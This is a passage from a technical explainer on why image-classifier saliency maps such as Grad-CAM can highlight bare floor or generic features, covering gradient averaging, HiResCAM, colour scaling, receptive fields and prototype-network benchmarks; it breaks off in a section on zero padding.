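# Saliency maps whose brightest region lies in empty space or on generic features such as paws

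## What a saliency map shows and what its brightest region is taken to mean

A saliency map scores each part of an input image for its importance to a model's output. People usually lay the map over the image as a transparent layer of colour, with blue for low scores and red for high ones. The model is most often an image classifier, a program that picks a label for a photograph from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading those weights about why the model labelled a particular photograph "dog". A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one computed for a finished model without changing the model. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, name medical imaging and industrial inspection among the fields that use such classifiers.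 They point out that users in these fields need to know whether a correct label came from meaningful evidence or from a shortcut in the background.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog standing on a pale floor in front of a dark wall. Two classifiers correctly label it "dog", and someone computes a saliency map for each. In the first map, the brightest region, meaning the area with the highest values, lies on bare floor beside the dog. In the second, it lies on the front paws. Both maps look odd, because the floor isn't part of the dog and cats have paws too. Knowing how the maps were computed helps in deciding whether something is wrong and, if so, whether the fault lies with the map or the classifier.

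### From photograph to class score

Researchers devised most of these methods for convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the previous layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of values that are high where the filter's pattern is present. The value at one position of the grid is an activation, and a filter together with its feature map is a channel. Early filters respond to edges and colours, and later ones respond to things like fur or a snout. The layers also shrink the grid, so a photograph 224 pixels wide can end up as hundreds of channels, each with a feature map of 7 by 7 cells.

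An activation depends only on a limited part of the photograph, called its receptive field. A filter three cells wide in the first layer covers three pixels across. A second such filter on top of it covers five, and the receptive field grows faster after each layer that shrinks the grid. By the last layers, it is usually much wider than the patch of image that matches the cell's position in the grid.

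The final layers turn the feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods mostly work on the logit because the probability of "dog" can go up just from a drop in the logits of other classes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

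Class activation mapping, or CAM, comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It applies to networks with a very simple last step, in which the classifier adds up each feature map over all its positions and takes a weighted sum of the totals. Write $a_k(r)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at grid position $r$, and $w_{ck}$ for the weight that links channel $k$ to class $c$. CAM gives each position the weighted sum of its own activations:

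$$m_c(r)=\sum_k w_{ck}\,a_k(r).$$

These values form the map. Apart from a constant, they add up to the logit, because summing over positions first or channels first gives the same total. CAM therefore divides the score among the cells.

The price is the restriction to one architecture. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the later layers of standard networks and retrain them, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed the following year, works on an ordinary convolutional network as it stands. The user picks a class $c$ with logit $y^c$ and a convolutional layer, normally the last one, with feature maps $A^k$. Backpropagation gives the gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, which is the rate at which the logit would rise if the activation at position $(i,j)$ rose slightly. Grad-CAM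 averages this gradient over all $Z$ positions to get a single weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big).$$

The output is a grid as coarse as the feature maps. Software enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph and colours it. In a CAM-type network, the averaged gradients equal the CAM weights up to a constant factor. In other networks, the averaging discards information about where on the grid the gradient was high, which is a source of error.

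The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy version of the dog photograph, where the grid has four cells and the network has three channels, for snouts, paws and smooth pale surfaces. The classifier adds up the activations and gives the channels weights of 2, 1 and −1 for "dog".

| Cell | Snout channel | Paw channel | Pale-surface channel | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
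| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paws | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Floor | 0 | 1 | 6 | −5 | 0 |

The "dog" logit is 4 + 0 + 5 − 5 = 4, and the brightest region is the paws. After the ReLU, the wall and the floor look the same, although the wall adds nothing to the logit and the floor lowers it by 5. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted to see only the evidence in favour of a class.

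They also called Grad-CAM "class-discriminative", meaning that the map finds the category someone asked about. Their main example was a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The map for "tiger cat" covered only the cat and the map for "boxer" only the dog, whereas guided backpropagation, an older pixel-level method, gave nearly identical pictures for both. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in a short companion paper also titled *Grad-CAM*, showed workers maps of images that contained two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. Workers were right 61% of the time when the map combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, against 44% for guided backpropagation alone. That was a real advance in 2016. But the dog and cat in the photograph stand in different places, so a map only had to highlight the right place. The example doesn't test the case of a lone dog whose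 paws could equally belong to a cat.

The name "Grad-CAM" has also become less specific than the formula suggests. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and have no feature maps in the original sense, so anyone applying Grad-CAM to them must choose what to use as $A^k$. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible ways to do this on one standard model. They tried many of them on a photograph of a terrier. Some maps concentrated on the object, some on its surroundings, and some were almost inverted. Of the 175 papers in their audit, 101 cited only methods built for convolutional networks. A bright patch of floor in a transformer's map can therefore result from a choice that the paper never mentions.

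### Pixel gradients and occlusion

Gradient methods compute the derivative of the logit with respect to the image's pixels. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the logit near the given photograph by a linear function of the pixels and scored each pixel by the size of its coefficient. For colour images, they took the largest score across the three colour channels. A small change of colour at a bright pixel would therefore change the logit a lot, but the map doesn't show whether increasing the pixel's value would raise or lower the logit, because the method discards the coefficient's sign. These maps are fine-grained and need only one backward pass, but Eshghi and colleagues warn that gradient methods in general measure local sensitivity, which need not be the same as causal contribution.

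Occlusion does not use gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the score of a patch $p$ as $f(x)-f(\mathcal P_p(x))$, which is the output for the image minus the output for the same image with the patch replaced. The method is slow because the classifier must run once for every patch position. The score also depends on what replaces the patch. A grey square on a pale floor adds four new edges, while a square of matching pale colour changes almost nothing, so the two can give the same piece of floor different scores.

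### Enlargement and colour

Two routine steps of display can mislead the eye even when every number in the grid is right.

Stretching a 7 by 7 grid over an image 224 pixels wide makes each cell 32 pixels wide, and *F-CAM* (2021) gives an enlargement factor of up to 32 for common networks such as ResNet50. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, places each cell's value at the centre of its tile and blends smoothly between neighbours. This produces a smooth bright region whose centre is easily mistaken for a position accurate to within a few pixels. Suppose a paw ends 104 pixels from the left edge, and the cell spanning pixels 96 to 128 has the highest value because the tip of the paw reaches into it. The centre of the bright region then falls at pixel 112, on bare floor, even though nothing has gone wrong in the classifier or the scoring.

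Finer grids help locate objects. When Zhou and colleagues raised GoogLeNet's grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, its error in locating objects fell from 49% to 43%, even though the original network was the better classifier. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) argues that a more basic problem is bilinear interpolation, which uses only adjacent cells and ignores the region of the image that each cell depends on. The paper proposes spreading each cell's value according to its receptive field instead.

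The colour scale is the other trap, and probably the worse one. Software normally rescales each map by its own minimum and maximum:

$$\hat L=\frac{L-\min L}{\max L-\min L}.$$

The highest value in each map becomes 1 and gets the deepest red, whatever it was before. If the map with the bright floor peaks at 0.02 and the map with the bright paws peaks at 5, both peaks come out equally red, and a viewer can't tell that one is 250 times the other. If the toy grid skips the ReLU, the map is signed, and its values of 4, 0, 5 and −5 become 0.9, 0.5, 1 and 0. The irrelevant wall, whose value was 0, then gets a colour from the middle of the scale.

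*Visual-TCAV* (2024), which draws maps for concepts such as stripes, compared several ways of scaling and found that scaling each image separately substantially raised the values on images that did not contain the concept. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, had the same problem with photographs of barley grains. They addressed it by using one scale for a whole set of maps, set by the 99th percentile of the values instead of the maximum. With the maximum, a single extreme cell would make all the others look pale, a weakness that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also notes.

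*Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports Grad-CAM values very close to zero when the network's output approaches 1. The slope of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so a map computed from the probability fades as the classifier becomes confident. The paper's formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, so any map whose whole range is smaller than that constant stays in the dark half of the scale. Without the constant, the same map would have a bright red peak.

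### Activation, attribution and reliance

People use the word "important" for three different quantities, and the toy photograph separates them.

An activation is the value of a feature map at one position, regardless of how later layers use it. The highest activation in the toy grid is the 6 on the bare floor, in the pale-surface channel. An accurate picture of the raw activations would therefore be brightest on the floor.

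An attribution is the share of an output that an explanation method assigns to part of the image. CAM assigns −5 to the floor, while Grad-CAM assigns 0. Both values are correct under their methods' formulas, so an attribution means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

A model's reliance on part of an image is the change in its output when that part is changed. If covering the floor sets all its activations to zero and leaves the other cells alone, the logit rises from 4 to 9. The classifier's score therefore depends on the floor, even though Grad-CAM leaves that cell blank. Covering the paws lowers the logit from 4 to −1, a change of 5, which equals their attribution.

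That match depends on the toy model's simple last step. Suppose instead that the later layers use only the evidence from the head and paws, 4 and 5, and cap the total at 4. The sum of 9 is well above the cap, so a small change in either has no effect, every gradient is zero, and the Grad-CAM map is blank. Covering either the head or the paws leaves the logit at 4, but covering both drops it to 0. Neither gradients nor occluding one small patch at a time reveals this dependence. Any claim that a model relies on part of an image must therefore specify the part and the change made to it. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes the gradient half of this problem, which it calls saturation.

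### "The bright part is what the model used"

Most readers of a saliency map assume that the model relied on the regions with high attribution, and the literature has encouraged this assumption. Zhou and colleagues wrote that a class activation map indicates the regions "used by the CNN" to identify a category. Eshghi and colleagues, though careful about gradients, still describe such a map as a view of where the model looked. Sarpong and Commey object to this inference. They argue that most attribution methods produce associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

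*Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) presents saliency maps for images with one colony and explains that the highlighted areas contribute most strongly to the model's predictions. It then faults Grad-CAM because its bright areas overlap little with the colony. This criticism assumes that the classifier used the colony, which the maps were meant to determine. The paper acknowledges that none of its maps clearly reveals a direct causal link between the colony and the assigned class.

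Molnar's chapter gives a real example similar to the dog on the floor. A network labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book, while two gradient methods highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Molnar finds the Grad-CAM result senseless but admits that there is no ground truth to check it against. The network may have used something near the book, or the map may be wrong, and examining the picture more closely will not show which.

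The usual inference is best treated as a prediction about the classifier. For the dog on the pale floor, the prediction is that replacing the patch of floor where the map is brightest will lower the "dog" logit more than replacing a patch of the same size elsewhere.

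## Bright regions the classifier cannot use

Suppose someone runs this check on the first map by replacing the bright patch of floor, and the "dog" logit doesn't change. Saturation could be the reason, as in the example with the cap. A simpler explanation in some networks is that the bright cell has no connection to the logit, and Grad-CAM highlights it because of how the method averages gradients.

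### One weight for a whole feature map

Take a network with a single channel and a grid of only two cells, one on the dog and one on the floor. The activation is 1 on the dog and 3 on the floor. The final layer has a separate weight for each cell, 2 for the dog and 0 for the floor, so the logit is

$$y=2\cdot 1+0\cdot 3=2.$$

The floor's activation could be 3 or 3,000 and the logit would still be 2.

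Grad-CAM starts with the correct gradients, 2 at the dog and 0 at the floor. It then averages them into a single weight of 1 and multiplies the whole feature map by that weight, which gives 1 on the dog and 3 on the floor.

| | Dog | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient of the logit | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit when the activation is set to zero | 2 | 0 |

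The usual colour scale shows the floor in the deepest red, even though the classifier cannot use it, and the dog, which supplied the entire logit, in the deepest blue.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this error and proposed the method in the fourth row. HiResCAM skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and only then adds up the channels:

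$$H^c=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Both methods need the same gradients, so HiResCAM costs no more to compute.

Draelos and Carin point out that each channel can enter a Grad-CAM map only as a scaled copy of its feature map, with or without the signs reversed. If the later layers treat the same activation differently in different places, the copy can't show it. In the two-cell network, if the weights are 4 for the dog and −2 for the floor, the average is still 1 and the Grad-CAM map is still (1, 3). But the floor now lowers the logit by 6, even though Grad-CAM marks it as the strongest evidence for "dog". With weights of 2 and −2, the average is 0 and the map is blank, although covering either cell would change the logit.

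HiResCAM has a proof for networks whose last feature maps go directly into a single fully connected layer. This layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position, and the logit is the sum of the products of weight and activation, plus a constant. The gradient for each activation is its weight, so HiResCAM displays the same products that the network adds up. In the example, its values sum to 2, which is the logit.

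The Grad-CAM values sum to 4, which would be the logit of a different network that gives both cells a weight of 1. More generally, *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) treats Grad-CAM as an explanation of a substitute model that is linear in the average of each feature map. This substitute can be badly wrong if the real network's output depends on where on the grid an activation occurs.

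To see how much the two methods differ on photographs, Draelos and Carin trained variants of two standard networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, on a collection with 20 kinds of object. They then measured the distance between each map and the locations the model used. The average distance per class was always 0 for HiResCAM, as the proof already guaranteed, and ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's maps therefore differed from the locations the model used for every class, but it's hard to tell from these distances how badly the maps would mislead a viewer.

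Their survey is more worrying. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps without being told which method had produced which. For images labelled "dog", workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be more focused on the dog in 53% of cases, against 26% for HiResCAM. People looking for a sensible map will therefore often prefer the one with the error in it. The paper also includes chest scans in which a model had predicted lung abnormalities. Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These are a few selected pictures, so they don't show how often this happens.

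### Where averaging does no harm

Many modern networks are immune to this error at their last convolutional layer. They end in the simple last step that CAM requires, which averages each feature map (global average pooling) and takes a weighted sum of the averages (a linear layer). With $Z$ positions and one weight $w_k$ per channel, and leaving out the constant,

$$y^c=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij},\qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w_k}{Z}.$$

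The gradient on the right doesn't depend on the position $(i,j)$, so averaging it over positions leaves it unchanged, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. Draelos and Carin prove this and add that CAM's map is also the same once rescaled. They list ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet as networks of this kind. For their own experiment, they had to use variants without the pooling step, because otherwise the maps would have been identical.

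The two-cell network can't exist in this form, because pooling forces both cells to share a weight. If the shared weight is 2, the logit is 2 × (1 + 3)/2 = 4, and both methods give 1 for the dog and 3 for the floor. The floor is still the brightest region, but the floor cell now supplies three quarters of the logit. This doesn't explain why a cell on bare floor might have such a high activation.

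The immunity holds only for the last convolutional layer. Computing Grad-CAM at an earlier layer, perhaps for a finer grid, puts more convolutions between the feature maps and the pooling step, so the gradient can again vary from place to place.

The two maps also agree when a small network of several layers, rather than a single linear layer, follows the pooling step. The logit still depends on each channel only through its average, so the gradient is the same at every position in a channel.

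In Draelos and Carin's proof, both methods agree because the network ends in global average pooling, as the compact network MobileNetV2 normally does. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) applied both methods to MobileNetV2's last layer and found the maps strikingly similar. The paper cites Draelos and Carin but attributes the similarity to the small size of the 7 by 7 grid. A small grid does not ensure agreement, because the methods can disagree completely about which cell is brightest even when there are only two cells.

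For the dog on the pale floor, the first thing to check is what the network does with its last feature maps. If it pools them and the saliency map comes from that layer, averaging didn't put the bright region on the floor. In VGG16, an older network that people still use, averaging could have put it there, because the network passes its last feature maps into three fully connected layers, and the first of these has separate weights for each position.

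### A theorem about a half-blind network

The two-cell example uses weights chosen to make Grad-CAM fail. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) used a theorem and then a trained network to find out whether Grad-CAM also fails when the weights are not chosen for that purpose.

The theorem concerns a very small network. One convolutional layer with $V$ filters processes a greyscale image, a ReLU removes negative activations, and a pooling step keeps the highest value in each small block. A single linear layer then computes the logit, with a separate weight for each position. Its weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, so the lower half of the image can't affect the logit, except for a thin strip near the boundary. The filters and the remaining weights are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$,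 as in a network before training.

Write $m$ for the patch of pixels under the filter at position $(i,j)$ and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ for the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The feature maps measure $h$ by $w$ before the pooling step and $h'$ by $w'$ after it. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[L_{ij}\big]\ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2 .$$

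The right-hand side is positive for any patch that isn't completely black, and the inequality holds in the lower half of the image as well as the upper half.

The proof starts with Grad-CAM's weight for a channel, which is an average of random numbers with mean zero and so is as likely to be negative as positive. At any position, the map before the final ReLU is the sum of these weights times the activations there. For fixed filters, this sum also follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and it spreads more widely where the activations are larger. The ReLU then replaces the negative half of the distribution with zero, which leaves a positive average. Finally, the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, to bound the size of the activations from below. The number 20 comes from this step. With 20 filters or fewer, the bound is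 uninformative, although the expected value is still positive.

None of these steps depends on the position being in the blind half, so a given patch has the same expected Grad-CAM value in either half of the image. The theorem doesn't show that Grad-CAM gives higher values to regions the network can't use. In any single random network, the map has about an even chance of being blank at a given blind position. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that Grad-CAM highlights all parts of the image with some activity, which is true of the average over many random networks but not of each map.

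The bound grows with the brightness of the patch, which fits the example of the pale floor fairly well. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels at 0.9 has a norm of 2.7, and one at 0.1 has a norm of 0.3, so the bound for a pale floor is nine times the bound for a dark wall. For a black patch, the bound is zero, and so is the Grad-CAM value itself, because a filter without a constant term gives zero on black. But this relation holds for filters that work directly on the pixels. In a deep network, the last layer responds to learned patterns, and a pale surface may not activate it at all.

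The theorem has two more important limits. First, it covers only untrained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recognise this as the main limitation, though they defend it by citing work in which networks stay close to their initial weights during training in certain regimes. Second, the theorem assumes a single linear layer after the pooling of small blocks. They argue that ending in one linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet, but a ResNet averages over the whole grid before its linear layer, so it has no separate weights for the lower half to set to zero.

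### The masked VGG16

Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran the experiment on a trained network of realistic size. They removed the last pooling step from VGG16, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. They then set every weight between the bottom nine rows of this grid and the first fully connected layer to zero, and kept those weights at zero throughout training.

Nine of the 14 rows make up 64% of the grid, but the part of the image that can't affect the output is much smaller, because the cells in the other five rows have receptive fields that reach far down the image. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced these fields back to the pixels and found that only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the output.

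The masked network still worked as a classifier. Trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 classes, it ranked the right label first for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. It ranked the right label in its top five for 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

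They built two test sets, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class. The visible seam makes these images unrealistic, so for STACK-GEN they asked an image generator for photographs of one animal stacked on another of the same kind. They cropped the results so that the lower animal lay mostly in the strip the classifier cannot see. In both sets, the channels that respond to the upper animal should respond to the lower one too, although only the upper one can affect the label.

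For each map, they divided the norm (again the square root of the sum of squares) of the values in the strip by the norm of the whole map. The table gives this ratio as a percentage and shows where each method gets its channel weights.

| Method | Source of the weight for each channel | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
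| XGradCAM | Gradients averaged in proportion to the activations | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| ScoreCAM | Score for the image after masking it with the feature map | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| AblationCAM | Fall in the score when the channel is removed | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Opti-CAM | A search for the weights that raise the score most | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern of variation in the activations | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
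| HiResCAM | No single weight, but a gradient at each position | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The measure takes a square root, so these numbers aren't percentages of the map's brightness. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49, not 24. On average, the Grad-CAM maps were therefore dimmer in the strip than elsewhere, while the EigenCAM maps were about as bright there as in the rest of the image. The measure doesn't record where each map peaks, so it doesn't show how often the brightest region falls in the strip. Still, any positive value there is an error, since nothing in the strip can affect the output.

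The table also shows that gradients are only part of the problem, since ScoreCAM and AblationCAM don't use them yet score almost the same as Grad-CAM. All three methods give each feature map a single weight. This treats the channel as equally important everywhere, which causes errors however carefully the method measures the channel's importance.

A bare floor differs from the second animal in these images. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made the test hard by filling the strip with content that was likely to activate the relevant channels. An empty floor lights up for the same reason only if some channel is active there and has a positive average weight because of what it contributes elsewhere. The experiment shows that a trained network can produce the error, but it doesn't measure how common the error is in photographs with an empty background.

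### What HiResCAM leaves out

HiResCAM gets a perfect score of zero because the bottom nine rows of the grid have no connection to the output. The gradient there is exactly zero, so multiplying it by any activation gives zero, regardless of the number of later layers. Draelos and Carin's proof requires a single fully connected layer, and VGG16 has three, so the proof does not guarantee that the values in the other five rows add up to the logit.

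Taimeskhanov and colleagues caution that HiResCAM leaves the bottom 136 pixel rows blank, or 61% of the image, although only 24% is hidden from the network. The network can use the upper 82 of those rows, about 37% of the image, but HiResCAM can never highlight them.

This happens because the method assigns credit to cells of the final grid rather than to pixels. A dog's paw 120 pixels from the top may well affect a cell in the fifth row, whose receptive field extends that far. HiResCAM then assigns the credit to the fifth row, which is displayed above the paw, between pixels 65 and 80. The exact edge of the blank area comes from enlarging the grid. The fifth row is centred at about pixel 72 and the empty sixth row at about pixel 88, so the colour fades out between them and is gone by pixel 89.

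HiResCAM is a good check on a bright region in a Grad-CAM map, provided the comparison uses the same layer. If a bright patch of floor goes dark when HiResCAM replaces Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM's gradient averaging caused the brightness. A dark area in a HiResCAM map is weaker evidence that the classifier ignored that area, because pixels there may have affected the output through a cell elsewhere in the feature map.

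### Four photographs with separate classifiers

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same fault earlier with a different design. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and passed each one separately through the convolutional layers. Each photograph also had its own classification head (the final layers that produce the logits), so it could not influence the logits of the other three. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belonged to the same class. They then sought an explanation of the top-left head's logit for that class.

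Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs because it averages the gradient over the whole grid. The gradient is nonzero only in the top-left quarter, but Grad-CAM applies a quarter of that region's average everywhere. The other CAM methods tested failed in the same way, except for Layer-CAM, which doesn't pool its gradients. Multiplying each input by its own gradient also avoided the error, as did occlusion, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the classifier's output.

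The test included ResNet-152, which normally pools over the whole grid. Giving each photograph its own head removes the protection of global pooling, because each head pools only over its own quarter. Rao and colleagues accept that this fully disconnected design might seem artificial, and they also tested the ordinary arrangement, in which all four photographs feed one set of logits through global pooling. In that arrangement, Grad-CAM at the final layer located the right photograph about as well as multiplying activations by gradients did, as expected if the two maps are the same under global pooling.

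### Later CAM methods and transformers

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a short version by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau for a 2025 conference, repeats the theorem and the table without adding newer networks. Much of the work on new CAM methods addresses other faults. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) reviews several successors to Grad-CAM and describes the drawback of averaging as coarse maps that miss small or faint features. Some of the remedies it reviews reduce noise in the gradients. That may produce better-looking maps, but it can't fix the two-cell example, where the gradients of 2 and 0 are already exact and their average is still 1.

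A standard vision transformer processes the image patches and one extra entry, called the class token, but passes only the class token's final value to the classification head. If someone uses the last layer's output as the feature map for Grad-CAM, changing a patch's value there can't change the logit, so the gradient is zero at every patch. Wall and colleagues found that last-layer maps can come out nearly blank for this reason.

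Another adaptation they list weights the patches by the gradient at the class token. At the output of the last layer, this repeats the error of the two-cell network in an extreme form, because the weight comes from the class token, which is all the head uses, and is applied only to the patches, which the head does not use. A common alternative, found in the library pytorch-grad-cam, takes the feature map from before a layer's attention step. The patches can still affect the class token there, so a bright patch can at least affect the output.

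*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on the last layer of ViT-Tiny, a small transformer. Its deletion test removes parts of the image in the order given by the map and tracks the model's score, so a lower result means the map ranked the important parts higher. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, slightly worse than a random order (0.480). Attention rollout, which follows the transformer's attention through its layers, scored 0.221 on the same model.

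The audit attributes Grad-CAM's poor deletion score to a mismatch between the method and the transformer. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because in the audit's own figures Grad-CAM scored between 0.495 and 0.525 even on convolutional networks, for which it was designed. A poor deletion score can also have many causes besides Grad-CAM's use of a single weight per channel. Isolating the effect of that weighting would require comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on the same layer of the same transformer.

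## Empty regions that carry information from elsewhere in the image

If the patch of floor stays bright when HiResCAM replaces Grad-CAM, averaged gradients can't explain the brightness, and the "dog" logit does depend on the activation in that grid cell. People who conclude from this that the classifier found something in the floor are also assuming, usually without saying so, that a grid cell represents the pixels underneath it.

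Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) write in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* that users usually equate the highlighted region with its receptive field, and that this is only sometimes correct. A cell over bare floor can hold information about the dog beside it or the edge of the image, or, in a vision transformer, about the whole image.

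### A floor cell that responds to the dog

Suppose a photograph is a row of four patches. A dog fills the second, and the other three show bare floor. A filter for fur computes each cell's activation by adding half the fur in the cell's own patch to all the fur in the patch on its left. The classifier adds the four activations to get a "dog" logit of 9.

| | Floor | Dog | Floor | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
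| Fur in the patch | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit when the activation is set to zero | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit when a different piece of floor replaces the patch | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are both brightest at the third cell, which lies over the floor. Both maps correctly show that the classifier uses this cell, because setting its activation to zero lowers the logit by 6. But the classifier doesn't use the floor pixels under the cell, since replacing them changes nothing, while replacing the dog lowers the logit to zero.

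Real filters needn't be this lopsided, but ordinary training doesn't prevent it. In a network with global average pooling, an activation's position on the grid doesn't affect the logit, so the network can get the label right with filters that respond off-centre. Several layers of such filters can carry information much farther than one patch.

### Changing the pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues measured this dependence in part-prototype networks. These networks are not post-hoc explainers, because the explanation is part of the computation that produces the label. The best-known one, ProtoPNet, learns a set of prototypes, each a list of numbers that represents a part such as a bird's wing. It compares each prototype $p$ with the list of activations $z_j$ at every cell $j$ of the last grid:

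$$\mathrm{sim}(p,z_j)=\log\frac{\lVert z_j-p\rVert_2+1}{\lVert z_j-p\rVert_2+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a very small constant. The closer the match, the higher the value. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype and computes the class scores from a weighted sum of these. To show the user which part matched, software enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. The box therefore depends on the same premise as a CAM map.

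The benchmark uses photographs from a standard collection of 200 bird species. For each photograph, Sacha and colleagues took the prototype with the highest activation and drew the smallest box containing the highest tenth of values in its enlarged similarity map. They then tried to lower that activation by changing only pixels outside the box, using projected gradient descent, a search that makes many small changes to an image. If the activation depended only on the pixels inside the box, the search could not lower it.

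| Network | Fall in activation | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The shift is 100% minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where the overlap is their shared area divided by the area they cover together. The fall in activation is the most direct evidence. It compares the highest activation anywhere on the grid before and after the change, so the activation at the original peak must have fallen by at least as much. The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because other prototypes may have matched parts of the bird outside the box.

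These results also come from a deliberate search for harmful changes, so they show that distant pixels can affect the activation, but not how much of it those pixels normally supply.

The width of the receptive field seems to matter. When Sacha and colleagues built ProtoPNet on VGG16 instead of ResNet-34, the fall in activation was only 7.0%, which they think is probably because VGG16 has a narrower receptive field. But TesNet's activation fell by only 3.4% even with ResNet-34. They suspect this is because TesNet measures similarity differently, since removing its special training terms had little effect.

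A network can also learn to depend less on distant pixels. Sacha and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet on images with random rectangles covered, and penalized it whenever hiding everything outside the highlighted region changed the similarity map. The fall in activation shrank to 1.7%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76%, so ProtoPNet could evidently tell the birds apart without the outside information.

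### Bright edges on a blank image

The second mechanism starts at the border of the image. A filter three cells wide covers a cell and its neighbour on each side, but a cell at the border lacks one of those neighbours. Most convolutional networks fill the gap by surrounding each feature map with a frame of zeros, called zero padding. Later filters can detect this frame, even though it isn't part of the photograph.

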